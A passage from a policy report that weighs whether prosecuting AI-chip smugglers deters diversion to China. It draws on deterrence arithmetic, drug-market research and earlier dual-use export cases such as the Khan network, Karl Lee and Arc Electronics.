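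Real markups give much higher break-even chances of being caught. The next table uses the early order that cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million, and a sale of ten B300 servers at the highest prices of November 2026. The losses of $10 million and $20 million are still invented, as is the one-tenth share for a participant who doesn't own the business.

| Deal | Gain | Break-even chance if the loss is $10 million | Break-even chance if the loss is $20 million |
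|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | $2 million | 17% | 9% |
| Early order, whole markup | $53 million | 84% | 73% |
| Early order, one-tenth of the markup | $5.3 million | 35% | 21% |
| Ten B300 servers, whole markup | $28 million | 74% | 58% |
| Ten B300 servers, one-tenth of the markup | $2.8 million | 22% | 12% |

If the chance of capture is between 5 and 22 percent, prosecution probably would not deter a person who keeps most of the markup. At 22 percent, the organiser of the ten-server deal would have to value the loss from being caught at about $100 million before refusing the deal. At 5 percent, the figure would be about $530 million. Most people probably would not consider any prison sentence that great a loss, so raising the maximum penalty would do little to deter this group.

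For people who take only one-tenth of the markup, the break-even chance of being caught is between 12 and 35 percent, close enough to the estimated odds that a few more arrests might deter some of them. Someone with more to lose, such as $100 million in shares and reputation, should refuse a $2.8 million cut if the chance of being caught is above 3 percent.

This fits the idea that prosecution works best on insiders at established firms. But the Super Micro indictment alleges that a co-founder with a great deal to lose took part for about two years. If the allegation is true, he either thought he was very unlikely to be caught or did not weigh the risk this way.

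### How many people are looking

BIS has few staff in the places where chips are diverted. According to Grunewald and Fist, in 2025 it had six export control officers, who inspect goods and investigate abroad, for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. One of them covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which most of the alleged schemes passed. As of May 2024, BIS reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also reportedly limit its investigations inside China, so officers have to detect smuggling by checking whether chips are missing from where they should be in other countries.

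Gerut reports that Congress approved an additional $44 million for BIS to combat illicit technology exports, along with new enforcement posts and provisions for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The administration had asked for an increase from $191 million to $313 million for fiscal year 2026, so Congress seems to have granted about a third of that. For fiscal year 2027 the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, but judging by the previous year, Congress may not provide that much.

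Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that even the full $450 million would not give the bureau enough resources for its task, partly because its technology is out of date. They rate visits to data centres as highly effective but too costly for routine use. Grunewald and Fist argue that more enforcement would pay for itself, since several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have brought penalties of over $200 million. That depends on the offender having assets that the United States can seize, which a server maker has but a shell company seldom does.

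If doubling the export control workforce also doubled the chance of capture, the estimated range would rise from 5–22 percent to 10–44 percent. That assumption is optimistic, because the easiest cases come first. At those odds, many people working for a small cut should refuse, but those keeping the whole markup at November 2026 prices should still accept unless they have far more than $20 million to lose. The new agents would also need years to build their first cases, so diverters would have little reason to think the chance of capture had changed before about 2029.

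## Whether arrested members are replaced

An arrest reduces diversion only until someone takes over the arrested person's business. Nobody has yet tracked a chip-smuggling group's customers after an arrest to see whether they found another supplier. Researchers have studied replacement in drug markets for forty years, because police arrest so many drug sellers. Most drug markets recover within a year or two, but a few have stayed depressed for longer, apparently because the arrests removed people or methods that were hard to replace.

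### Enforcement as a tax

Drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the standard model of drug enforcement in their 1986 essay *Risks and Prices*. In this model, dealers charge more to make up for the risk of prison, much as deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safety. Arresting more dealers therefore works like a tax, which raises the price and makes customers buy less.

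The size of the tax on each item depends on the yearly chance of capture (p), the loss from being caught, expressed in money (L), and the number of items the dealer sells in a year (N):

risk premium per item = p × L / N

Suppose a chip diverter has a 5 percent chance of being caught each year, values the loss from being caught at $10 million, and moves 1,000 chips a year. The diverter will want $500,000 a year for taking the risk, or $500 a chip. That is less than 2 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip, so a Chinese company that badly wants chips would hardly notice it. The next table varies the chance of being caught and the number of chips moved. Its percentages are shares of the $30,000 price.

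| Yearly chance of capture | 100 chips a year | 1,000 chips a year | 10,000 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,000 (17%) | $500 (1.7%) | $50 (0.2%) |
| 25% | $25,000 (83%) | $2,500 (8%) | $250 (0.8%) |
| 50% | $50,000 (167%) | $5,000 (17%) | $500 (1.7%) |

If large and small operators faced the same risk of prosecution, it would drive out small diverters first, because large operators spread that risk over more chips. But large orders are probably more likely to attract agents, since they leave more records and prompt more questions from suppliers.

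The table understates the premium, partly because it assumes that diverters keep the extra money after an arrest. If courts confiscate it, the premium rises by only $26 a chip at 5 percent odds but doubles at 50 percent. The table also understates the premium because a scheme involves several people, who each want payment for their own risk. Five people with the odds and losses of the first example would together add $2,500 a chip.

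Growth in the trade can cancel out growth in enforcement. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) describes a market that grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, which halves the risk to each dealer. BIS's enforcement budget has more than doubled since 2024, but that raises the risk to each smuggler only if smuggling has grown more slowly.

Seizures cost chip smugglers much more than they cost drug smugglers. In 1990 the wholesale price of cocaine in Colombia was about 1 percent of its American retail price, while compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent and for the risk of violence 33 percent. A cocaine smuggler can therefore replace a lost shipment cheaply, but a chip smuggler loses about $30,000 with each chip. If agents seized 5 percent of smuggled chips, smugglers would have to buy about 105 for every 100 they delivered. That would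 add nearly $1,600 to the cost of each delivered chip, three times the prison premium in the first example.

Black-market prices suggest that the tax model doesn't currently fit the chip trade well. At the highest asking price of November 2026, a B300 server cost about $2.8 million more in China than in the United States, or $350,000 for each of its eight chips. The largest premium in the table is only $50,000. In a competitive market, new smugglers would enter and undercut one another until the price covered little more than their costs and risks. Smugglers may think the risk is far greater than it seems, but more likely they can't get enough chips to meet demand. If so, an arrest can still reduce diversion by cutting off a source of chips, while the added risk for other smugglers would mostly reduce their profits instead of raising the price.

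### Drug prices after decades of arrests

Cocaine became cheaper as American courts imprisoned more dealers, although it should have become more expensive if enforcement works like a tax. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985. Over the same period, the price fell by three-quarters after adjusting for purity and inflation.

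Other changes, such as less violence between dealers and more efficient distribution, may have pushed the price down. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt tried to isolate the effect of prison. They estimated that a fifteenfold increase in imprisonment for drug offences between 1980 and 2000 raised cocaine prices by only 5 to 15 percent, according to Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015).

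Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* They concluded that prohibition itself raises drug prices far above what a legal market would charge, but found little evidence that more arrests, imprisonment or seizures raise them further. There were few studies, and all had substantial problems. The International Drug Policy Consortium published a comment on the review, *Une preuve de plus sur l’inefficacité des interventions de réduction de l’offre* (2014), which also concludes that the effects seem small. It adds that researchers lack good price data and rarely find a change in enforcement made for reasons unrelated to the market.

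The first few prosecutions may matter more than later ones. Caulkins and Reuter argue that a modest amount of enforcement brings most of the benefits of drug prohibition, because it forces dealers to hide and work inefficiently. American courts have convicted few chip smugglers so far, so additional cases may have a larger effect than they would in the cocaine trade.

Arrests can also make smuggling more attractive to those who remain. When the price of cocaine rises by 10 percent, users buy roughly 5 percent less, so dealers as a group take in about 4.5 percent more money. If Chinese chip buyers respond to prices in the same way, an arrest that makes chips scarcer increases the reward for replacing the arrested smuggler. But chip buyers may respond more strongly than cocaine users, since some of them can rent chips abroad instead.

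### Diverted routes in Mexico

Police usually crack down where crime is bad or getting worse, which makes the effects of a crackdown hard to measure. Dell dealt with this by studying close mayoral elections in Mexico between 2007 and 2010, when the National Action Party (PAN) was leading a campaign against drug trafficking. Towns where PAN candidates narrowly won were similar beforehand to towns where they narrowly lost, so later differences probably came from the crackdowns.

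After a PAN mayor took office, a town had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 inhabitants than a town with a mayor from another party. Most of the victims were traffickers killed by other traffickers, and the increase was concentrated in places valuable for smuggling. Dell infers that rivals were trying to take territory from groups weakened by the crackdowns. This fighting is unusually direct evidence of replacement, since it shows that other traffickers wanted the business.

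Trafficking also moved to other places. Dell built a model of the Mexican road network in which traffickers take the cheapest route to the American border while avoiding towns that the PAN had narrowly won. When the model predicted that a route would shift to a town, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 percent. Dell could not estimate how much trafficking moved and how much stopped, because that would require doubtful assumptions about drug cultivation and the share of drugs that police seize.

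Chip diverters can probably change routes at least as easily. They need a company, a warehouse and a freight forwarder in another transit country. Replacing a chip smuggler doesn't have to involve violence, because brokers don't control territory that others must take from them.

### Online drug markets

Cryptomarkets are websites that sell mostly drugs and conceal the identities of their users. Researchers can track the sellers, prices and customer reviews on these sites to see how a police operation affects them week by week. In November 2014, American and European police closed several of them in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed 7,280 dealers on five markets, three of which the police had closed.

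Prices did not rise after the operation. The number of active dealers fell at first, as did sales, which the researchers estimated from customer reviews. Both fell even on the two markets that the police had left alone, so the operation seems to have frightened people it did not target. But dealers began returning within weeks, and after about two months sales were higher than before the operation.

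The recovery did not seem to come from the dealers whose markets had closed. Among those who had sold only on the closed sites, 6 percent were selling on the two surviving sites under a recognisable name four weeks later, and 8 percent after twelve weeks. The data could not show whether the rest had quit and lost their customers to others or come back under new names. The weekly records were also incomplete. A study of 39 markets, *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, found that the number of sellers fell by 627 after Onymous and by 910 after the closure of Evolution, then the biggest market.

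In Operation Bayonet in 2017, the FBI shut down a market called AlphaBay without explanation. By then, Dutch police had secretly taken over Hansa, a smaller market where many AlphaBay users went next. The police ran it for 27 days, read users' messages and then announced what they had done.

*Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examined 220 sellers who joined a third site, Dream Market, that summer. Half had come from AlphaBay, 2 percent from Hansa and 8 percent from both. The remaining 40 percent had no traceable history, and their numbers grew just after the Hansa announcement. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of them were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old names, and with them their reputations and customers. The sellers from AlphaBay mostly carried on as before.

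Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its sellers would have moved to Dream Market anyway, and some of the 40 percent may have been real beginners. The study also covers only two months. Still, it suggests that police do more lasting damage by making criminals doubt one another than by only closing a business.

Sellers have since found ways to keep their reputations. In June 2025 European police closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than half a million users, and arrested eight people. Fares reports in *An archetypal drug market* that sellers reappeared on forums within hours, using digital signatures to prove they were the same people. But swindlers impersonated known sellers, and one of the markets that took in Archetyp's users disappeared within weeks. Fares recommends that police target the forums and signatures that make recovery possible.

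Chip brokers have no public ratings, so they depend more on personal contacts. If a broker turns out to have been helping the FBI for months, everyone who dealt with that broker becomes suspect. Hsu's agreement to help the authorities and the undercover agent in the New Jersey warehouse could both damage the trade in this way. Cooperation has this effect only once people learn of it, so prosecutors have a reason to publicise it after the investigation ends.

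### What an arrest does inside a network

Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, analysed communications within a Montreal drug-importing ring from a period when police were repeatedly seizing its shipments. The ring became less centralised, and different members became important over time. Morselli and Petit argue that this flexibility, though seemingly a strength, may have contributed to the ring's collapse, because police were watching closely as it adapted.

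*The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, 2014) used Dutch police intelligence to model a criminal network and simulate removing its members. Removals could make the network more efficient in the short term. But according to a summary in Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016), the study also found that repeated interventions gradually make a network easier to see, so police can identify the next replacements and wait for weaknesses to appear. One round of arrests followed by a long pause would therefore be the worst approach.

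More recent work raises doubts about whether networks become easier to see. Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, fitted a simulation to Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023. Simulated people, with roles such as broker, financier and transporter, chose whether to commit crimes and with whom to work. In the simulation, arresting the people who connected otherwise separate parts of the network worked best, but the benefits faded. Unsuccessful interventions could increase crime for a while, and some left a more fragmented network that was harder for police to monitor. In the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks?* (2025), Casper van Elteren concludes that well-meant strategies "can unintentionally strengthen the resilience of organised crime".

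In *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, Diviák (2024) based a similar simulation on a real street gang, out of concern that a network may become more cohesive as it recovers. All of these simulations depend on assumptions about how people choose new partners. They also start from police records, which Lambiotte (2025) describes as often incomplete, inaccurate and unreliable, partly because surveillance misses important conversations.

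Chip diversion schemes look much smaller than drug networks, at least in court papers. Five or six people may each do a different job, so arresting one can stop the scheme. A drug network with dozens of interchangeable transporters can usually keep operating after losing one. But indictments describe only the people prosecutors have identified, and a broker who appears in one scheme may have contacts in several others.

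### When replacement is slow

Caulkins and Reuter argue that a high-level drug dealer needs a source, customers and practical knowledge, which people usually learn by working with an established dealer. When there are few established dealers, new ones appear slowly. In a mature market, however, the remaining dealers can sell more, so an arrest has little effect on the market even if nobody new joins.

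In two cases, arrests or the break-up of a smuggling group may have caused a real shortage:

- LSD became scarce in the United States around 2001, after courts imprisoned a few key producers. The concerts where many distributors met their customers had also ended by then.
- Heroin prices in Australia tripled in 2001 and were still double their earlier level in 2003. Two large seizures in 2000 had no visible effect. But the second led investigators to a front company in Fiji, and in October they dismantled it and seized another 357 kilograms. This removed important smugglers and a cargo route that had looked lawful. Researchers still disagree about whether it caused the shortage.

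The Australian case is encouraging for chip investigators because dismantling an organisation seems to have achieved more than seizing its goods. It also shows that the effect of arrests depends heavily on what the arrested people controlled. The table below compares three roles in a chip scheme. Its entries are judgements based on court papers and the drug research, since nobody has measured how long it takes to replace people in these roles.

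| What a replacement needs | Broker | Insider at a server maker | Financier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce skills | Some, mostly learned from other brokers | Authority that usually takes years to earn | Few |
| Access to a supplier | Must persuade a supplier to open an account | Already has it | Relies on the broker |
| Trust | Needs the confidence of buyers and sellers | Must be willing to risk a career for outsiders | Must trust others with tens of millions of dollars |
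| Capital | Little, if the customer or financier pays | None | A great deal |
| Possible replacements | Many | Few | Probably many in China |

The insider's arrest should matter most, because few people at a server maker can get a held order released. After the FBI arrests one of them, the employer will probably watch the rest more closely, as Super Micro's later discipline of its sales staff suggests. The buyers could still look for an insider elsewhere, but few other companies can supply thousands of advanced servers.

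Brokers vary more in how easily they can be replaced. One who only passes messages between a buyer and a reseller is easy to replace, but one who has spent years building supplier accounts and earning Chinese customers' trust is much harder to replace, and can also tell prosecutors about both suppliers and customers. Front-company owners are the easiest to replace, as long as the broker remains free and suppliers accept the next company.

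Large orders need a lot of money up front, so losing a financier could stop an individual scheme. It would probably not reduce the trade for long, because many Chinese technology companies can afford the chips. Financiers are also often in China, out of reach of American agents.

The benefit of an arrest can be put as a rough sum:

chips kept out = chips moved per month × months until replacement × share that other smugglers do not supply

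Suppose a scheme smuggles 1,000 chips a month. If the broker replaces an arrested front-company owner within a month, the arrest stops at most 1,000 chips. If an arrested insider takes a year to replace and other smugglers make up half the shortfall, the arrest stops 6,000. In that case, arresting one insider would stop more chips than arresting five front-company owners.

Replacement may also be slower in a young market. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that enforcement works better before a trade has built up spare capacity and many connections between buyers and sellers. But they think a market can pass that stage when it is only a tenth or a fifth of its eventual size. Chip smuggling began in earnest only after the October 2022 controls, but the market may no longer be young. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

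### Many drug producers, few chip makers

Supporters of prosecution can object that drug markets recover because drugs come from so many people. More than two million Afghans helped grow and harvest opium poppies in the mid-2000s, according to Caulkins and Reuter, and over 25 years four regions were each at some point the main supplier of heroin to the United States. Nvidia makes nearly all the chips that smugglers want, so smugglers who lost access to those chips could not switch to suppliers in another country the way heroin traffickers did.

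That is a good reason to expect chip supplies to recover more slowly, but it doesn't make smugglers scarce. Nvidia's products pass lawfully through server makers, distributors, resellers and data centres in many countries, and smugglers need only a small part of that flow. As long as some of those companies sell without checking carefully, a new smuggler can find a source.

Controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine may be a closer parallel to chip export controls than arrests of drug dealers are, because they also restrict a lawful product that criminals need. American methamphetamine prices rose by 59 percent between 1994 and 1995 and by 44 percent between 1997 and 1998, when such controls caused shortages. Prices usually return to normal within a year or two of such shortages, as suppliers change their methods. Even an interruption that short would hurt chip buyers, because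 chips soon become obsolete.

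## Earlier prosecutions over nuclear, missile and Russian military supplies

The smuggling of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, is a closer precedent for chip diversion than the drug trade. For decades, governments have prosecuted people who supplied these goods to nuclear, missile and weapons programmes. Brokers used front companies to hide the final buyers, which were states or their contractors.

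In the best-documented cases, prosecutors put one American exporter out of business, but prosecution alone never ended an illicit trade. Governments usually imposed sanctions, seized money or tightened controls at about the same time, and no study seems to have separated the effects of those measures from those of the prosecutions. The best available evidence is therefore the order of events.

### The Khan network

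Abdul Qadeer Khan, known as the father of Pakistan's nuclear bomb, ran a network that secretly supplied the nuclear programmes of Libya, Iran and North Korea. According to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, the network had more than 50 key people in several countries.

The network collapsed before any court had dealt with its part in Libya's nuclear programme. In June 2003 a Swiss engineer, Friedrich Tinner, and his sons Urs and Marco, who made parts for the network, signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company. That October, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. Libya then gave up its programme under international pressure, according to the German broadcaster DW. Khan confessed in February 2004, and the Swiss investigation of the Tinners began only that year.

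Prosecutors in Switzerland, Germany and South Africa then convicted six members. The table shows what happened to them, to Khan and to his deputy.

| Person | Role | Outcome | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Ran the network | Pakistan pardoned him | Several years of house arrest |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Khan's deputy | No charges | 4 years in a Malaysian prison |
| Urs Tinner | Supplied parts and expertise | 50 months | Already served before the verdict |
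| Marco Tinner | Managed the family firm's accounts | 41 months | Already served before the verdict |
| Friedrich Tinner | Made the first contact with Khan | 2 years, suspended | 5 months |
| Gotthard Lerch | Made equipment for Libya's enrichment plant | 5½ years | 2 years |
| Gerhard Wisser | Worked with Lerch in South Africa | 18 years, suspended | Mostly house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges | Worked with Lerch in South Africa | 13 years, suspended | Mostly house arrest |

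Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* reports the Tinners' sentences, and DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* reports Geiges's. Excluding house arrest, time in custody totals about 14 years, or little more than three months each when averaged over 50 key people. The Tinners alone had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, mostly from Tahir, and the judges suspected they had hidden some of it.

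Prosecutors struggled to get evidence from other governments. A German court threw out Lerch's first trial in 2006 after finding that the government had withheld documents. Time reported that the CIA and British intelligence were reluctant to share information with the prosecutors. Malaysia refused to let Tahir travel to testify, and the court could not use his written statement because German law lets defendants cross-examine their accusers. Lerch eventually made a plea bargain, and Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* predicted that he would spend no more time in jail.

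The American government lobbied Switzerland not to charge the Tinners, who had helped the CIA. The Swiss government secretly ordered about 900,000 files of evidence destroyed, but enough copies survived for prosecutors to rebuild their case.

Recruiting insiders helped expose the network but made those insiders harder to punish. The threat of punishment may also have helped the CIA recruit them. The Swiss judges concluded that the Tinners cooperated mainly because they feared the consequences of refusing and wanted money at a time when Tahir was slow to pay. Chip prosecutors have an easier task because the Justice Department handles cooperating defendants and also brings the cases.

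Albright and Rietz argue that the Tinner verdict sends a "strong message of deterrence". But they report that about half a dozen of Khan's main accomplices, and many suppliers, never faced justice. Anyone thinking of joining a similar network could reasonably conclude from this record that prison was unlikely.

Prosecuting suppliers sooner might have achieved more. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, supplied Khan for more than 25 years. Stop Wapenhandel's *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman* reports that the authorities had known of his dealings with Khan since the late 1970s. In December 2005 a Dutch court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him and his companies €197,500, according to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005). Hibbs (2006) wrote in *The Unmaking of a Nuclear Smuggler* that by then "the damage was already done". The case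 shows how little a late conviction can achieve, but not whether an early one would have deterred other suppliers.

### Karl Lee

Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman better known as Karl Lee, allegedly supplied Iran's missile programme with graphite, high-strength steel and guidance components. American prosecutors have charged him twice but never tried him. The Manhattan district attorney charged him with 118 counts in April 2009 (Krzyzaniak, 2023, *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*), and federal prosecutors announced charges in 2014. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

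The U.S. Department of Justice said that Li's front companies had made more than 165 illegal dollar transactions since 2006, worth over $8.5 million. American agents could not reach his money in Chinese banks, so they seized about $6.9 million from accounts that those banks held in the United States, as the law allows. That was about four-fifths of the value of the transactions. On the same day, the Treasury sanctioned eight more of his front companies, and the Commerce Department added nine of his suppliers to the Entity List. Any later change in Li's business could have come from any of these measures.

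The first indictment did not put Li out of business. Ian Stewart and Daniel Salisbury of King's College London, who studied his companies for The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014), write that he reportedly earned $10 million from trade with Iran between 2009 and 2013. When the United States sanctioned one company, he often set up another soon afterwards, and he registered them in relatives' names. The 26 company names in the 2014 indictment belonged to only 12 documented companies. American officials had sometimes asked China to act against firms that had already closed or had never existed. China took little or no action against him in ten years.

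*Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018), another study from King's College London, reports that Li was still active four years after the second indictment. It describes a fourth version of the network, which had changed its shell companies' owners and officers but kept its core people and physical assets.

But the network also showed signs of trouble. In 2015 and 2016 it sued Chinese companies to make them complete sales, including some that local export control officials had tried to stop. Liu thinks the network may have been trying to recover its losses, in which case the American measures had probably hurt Li's finances. The lawsuits also suggest that some Chinese suppliers no longer wanted to sell to him.

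Li may have gone to prison in China in 2019. The evidence comes from a documentary film and is circumstantial. His older brother could not reach him, and a neighbour said he was in jail. In 2023, American prosecutors charged an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, with selling graphite to Iran between March 2019 and September 2022 through a company in Li's network. Li's younger brother owned 76 percent of that company. If Li was in prison for most of that time, his associates were able to replace him because they already had the factory, the customers and the company registrations.

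The trade may have been much smaller by then. *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Cheng, 2024) describes two payments through an American bank totaling only about $15,000. When the filmmakers visited the factory in August 2021, they found rusted machinery and no workers, although a satellite image from that October showed a truck beside its warehouse. The network may instead have stopped using dollars, which would hide its sales from American investigators.

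Iran still has suppliers. In September 2026 the United States sanctioned 13 more people and organisations, some of them in China and Hong Kong, for helping Iran obtain weapons and components, according to *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026).

### Arc Electronics

American agents could arrest most of the people behind Arc Electronics, a Texas company that sold microelectronics to Russia. Alexander Fishenko, a dual U.S.-Russian citizen, founded it in 1998. Between 2002 and 2012 it shipped about $50 million of goods to Russia, and its largest customers were certified suppliers to the Russian defence ministry. Its staff misled manufacturers about who would use the goods and misclassified the goods on export records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Agent Sentenced To 10 Years*.

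Many shipments went from New York's JFK airport through Finnish intermediaries to a front company in Saint Petersburg, according to *The ARC Electronics Network*, a case study by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Russian military buyers wanted American parts because they had decided the Chinese "supply crap", as one of Fishenko's contacts wrote.

In October 2012 prosecutors charged 11 people and two companies. Five of the 11, including Fishenko, pleaded guilty, a jury convicted three others in 2015, and the other three remained at large. Arc went out of business. Fishenko received ten years in prison, although prosecutors had asked for more than 18, according to Bloomberg Law's *CEO Gets Decade in Prison for Illegal Exports to Russia* (2016). Alexander Posobilov, who managed Arc's purchasing and went to trial, received 11 years and three months, according to the U.S. Department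 of Justice's *Exporter Of Microelectronics To Russian Military Sentenced To 135 Months In Prison*.

These punishments are far heavier than any in the Khan network, and they are probably a better guide to what convicted chip diverters can expect. Fishenko's sentence also covered acting as an unregistered agent of the Russian government, so a diverter without that charge might receive less. The court ordered him to forfeit just over $500,000, only about 1 percent of the value of the goods Arc had shipped.

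Helpers can receive much lighter sentences than organisers. Yi-Chi Shih, a Californian engineer, arranged for an American manufacturer to make chips with military uses and exported them to China. He got access to the manufacturer through an associate who posed as an American customer. Shih received 63 months in prison. Kiet Mai, presumably the same associate, pleaded guilty to smuggling and received 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison*. If courts treat people who pose as buyers in chip cases the same way, those people have much less to lose than the $10 million assumed in the earlier break-even calculations.

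The prosecutor in the Arc case said Fishenko's sentence sent "a powerful message of deterrence". Nobody seems to have measured whether Russian buyers struggled to replace Arc, or whether other exporters stopped. The Russian arms industry still depended on American chips in 2022, so its buyers must have found other suppliers. Arc had been shipping to Russia for at least ten years before the arrests, which gave other exporters little reason to expect a quick arrest.

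### Supplies to Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of 50 types of goods that Russia needed for its weapons, known as common high priority (CHP) goods. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) of the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute found that Russia's imports of these goods immediately fell to well under half of their pre-war level. Imports partly recovered in late 2022 as China sold more, but have stayed below half of the pre-war level for long periods. China now supplies about three-quarters of them.

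Prosecutions cannot explain the initial fall, because it happened before prosecutors could have investigated anyone for breaking the new rules. Supplies fell when manufacturers and distributors in the countries that imposed the controls stopped selling to Russia. Supplies later recovered mostly through sellers in China and Hong Kong, where American agents cannot make arrests. This pattern supports the gatekeeper view, since companies that obeyed the rules seem to have caused most of the fall.

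American prosecutors pursued people accused of supplying electronics to Russian buyers. A group of defendants in New York allegedly exported more than $7 million worth of semiconductors and other electronics to users linked to the Russian military, according to Evertiq's *Four arrested for supplying Russia with semiconductors*. In another case, a court sentenced Maxim Marchenko to three years in prison for obtaining American military-grade displays for Russian buyers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian International Money Launderer Sentenced to 36 Months in Prison*.

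Gerut reports that Russia imported $8.8 billion worth of materials for military production in the first ten months of 2023. The $7 million in the New York cases is less than a tenth of 1 percent of that, although much of that material was probably made in China and never subject to American law.

In February 2025, reporters for The Kyiv Independent's *We tried to buy American chips as a Russian defense manufacturer* posed as employees of a Russian military electronics company and wrote to about two dozen Russian dealers to ask for American chips. Ten confirmed that they could deliver, most within three months. Some of the chips offered had been made as recently as 2024. The reporters did not complete a purchase, so a few dealers may have promised more than they could deliver. But customs records showed dozens of companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, selling Western chips to the Russian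 dealers. With so many interchangeable sellers, arresting one would hardly affect the supply.

Enforcement seems to have made the goods more expensive. The Kyiv Independent, citing leaked emails from early 2022, reports that workarounds raised chip prices for Russian importers by about 40 percent. If Russia spends half as much as before at prices 40 percent higher, it gets about 36 percent of the earlier quantity.

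Other price data are harder to interpret. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a later edition of the KSE Institute's study, found that Russia paid China about four times as much for listed goods in 2025 as China's other customers did. But for most of the war, Russia paid its suppliers as a whole less than 50 percent above the world price, and the size of the difference depends heavily on how it is calculated. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9 percent for other countries.

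Only part of these increases can be a risk premium like the one drug dealers charge. A Chinese company that sells a Chinese-made machine tool to Russia breaks no Chinese law and risks American sanctions more than prison. It can charge more mainly because Russia has few other suppliers. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claims about what caused the price changes.

The trade data also leave out some of the smuggling. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs figures, the United Arab Emirates does not report its exports by product, and sellers have reason to hide shipments. B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups, found that re-exports of Western goods to Russia through China and Hong Kong rose from an average of $255 million a month before the sanctions to more than $300 million a month in the first two years afterward. That figure may include ordinary consumer goods, so it doesn't necessarily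 contradict the fall in war-critical imports.

Some supply routes did close. Shipments of mechanical and optical parts from Malaysia reached $20 million in August 2024, then fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Exports from India collapsed at about the same time, after American officials warned Indian banks. China remained the main supplier, and sold Russia $1.9 billion of high-priority goods in the first half of 2025, about 7 percent less than a year earlier, according to SCEEUS's *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*. At that rate, five days of Chinese sales equal the value of everything Arc sent to Russia over ten years.

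### How AI chips differ

AI chips differ from the goods in these cases in quantity, how long buyers will want them and how many companies make them.

| Trade | Reported scale | Who makes the goods | Buyer's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan network, sales to Libya | Tinners alone received 25.6 million francs | Specialist workshops in several countries | Ended when Libya gave up its programme |
| Karl Lee, sales to Iran | $8.5 million in known dollar transactions, 2006–14 | Li's own factory and other suppliers | Continuing |
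| Arc Electronics, sales to Russia | $50 million, 2002–12 | Several American manufacturers | Continuing |
| Military supplies to Russia | $8.8 billion in ten months of 2023 | Many companies in many countries | Grew with the war |
| AI chips to China | $510 million allegedly within weeks, in one case | Nvidia, for nearly all diverted chips | Renewed with each generation of chips |

Li's known dollar transactions would together have bought fewer than 300 AI chips at $30,000 each. They averaged about $52,000, and shipments that small can go unnoticed among ordinary parcels, so agents and compliance officers should find a large chip scheme easier to detect.

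However, stopping one shipment of AI chips achieves less than stopping one shipment of nuclear equipment. A uranium enrichment plant may not work without a particular type of valve, so a government that seizes the valves can delay the whole programme. A data centre that receives 900 of the 1,000 servers it ordered can still train AI models, only more slowly. To hold back Chinese AI developers, the United States has to stop a large share of the chips.

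Demand for AI chips is also harder to end. The Khan network lost its Libyan customer because a single government decided to abandon its nuclear programme. Many Chinese companies want AI chips, and they will want newer ones in a year or two. Their demand is more like Russia's demand for military supplies, which has continued through four years of sanctions and prosecutions. But Russian arms makers often need the exact part a weapon's design specifies, while some Chinese AI developers can rent chips abroad instead of buying them.

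The supply of AI chips should be easier to control than the supply of ordinary ones. Manufacturers sell nearly 1 trillion chips a year, most of them cheap components that distributors resell many times. James Byrne of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, told the Kyiv Independent that chip makers complain they can see only "one or two steps down" the supply chain. Congress acknowledged when it passed the 2018 Act that one country's controls on widely available goods tend to be less effective, Gerut notes. But a small number of American designers lead the market for advanced AI chips, according to *5G CATS* (2026). Nvidia can also refuse to service a diverted server, which isn't an option for makers of the microcontrollers used in missiles, because those chips aren't serviced.

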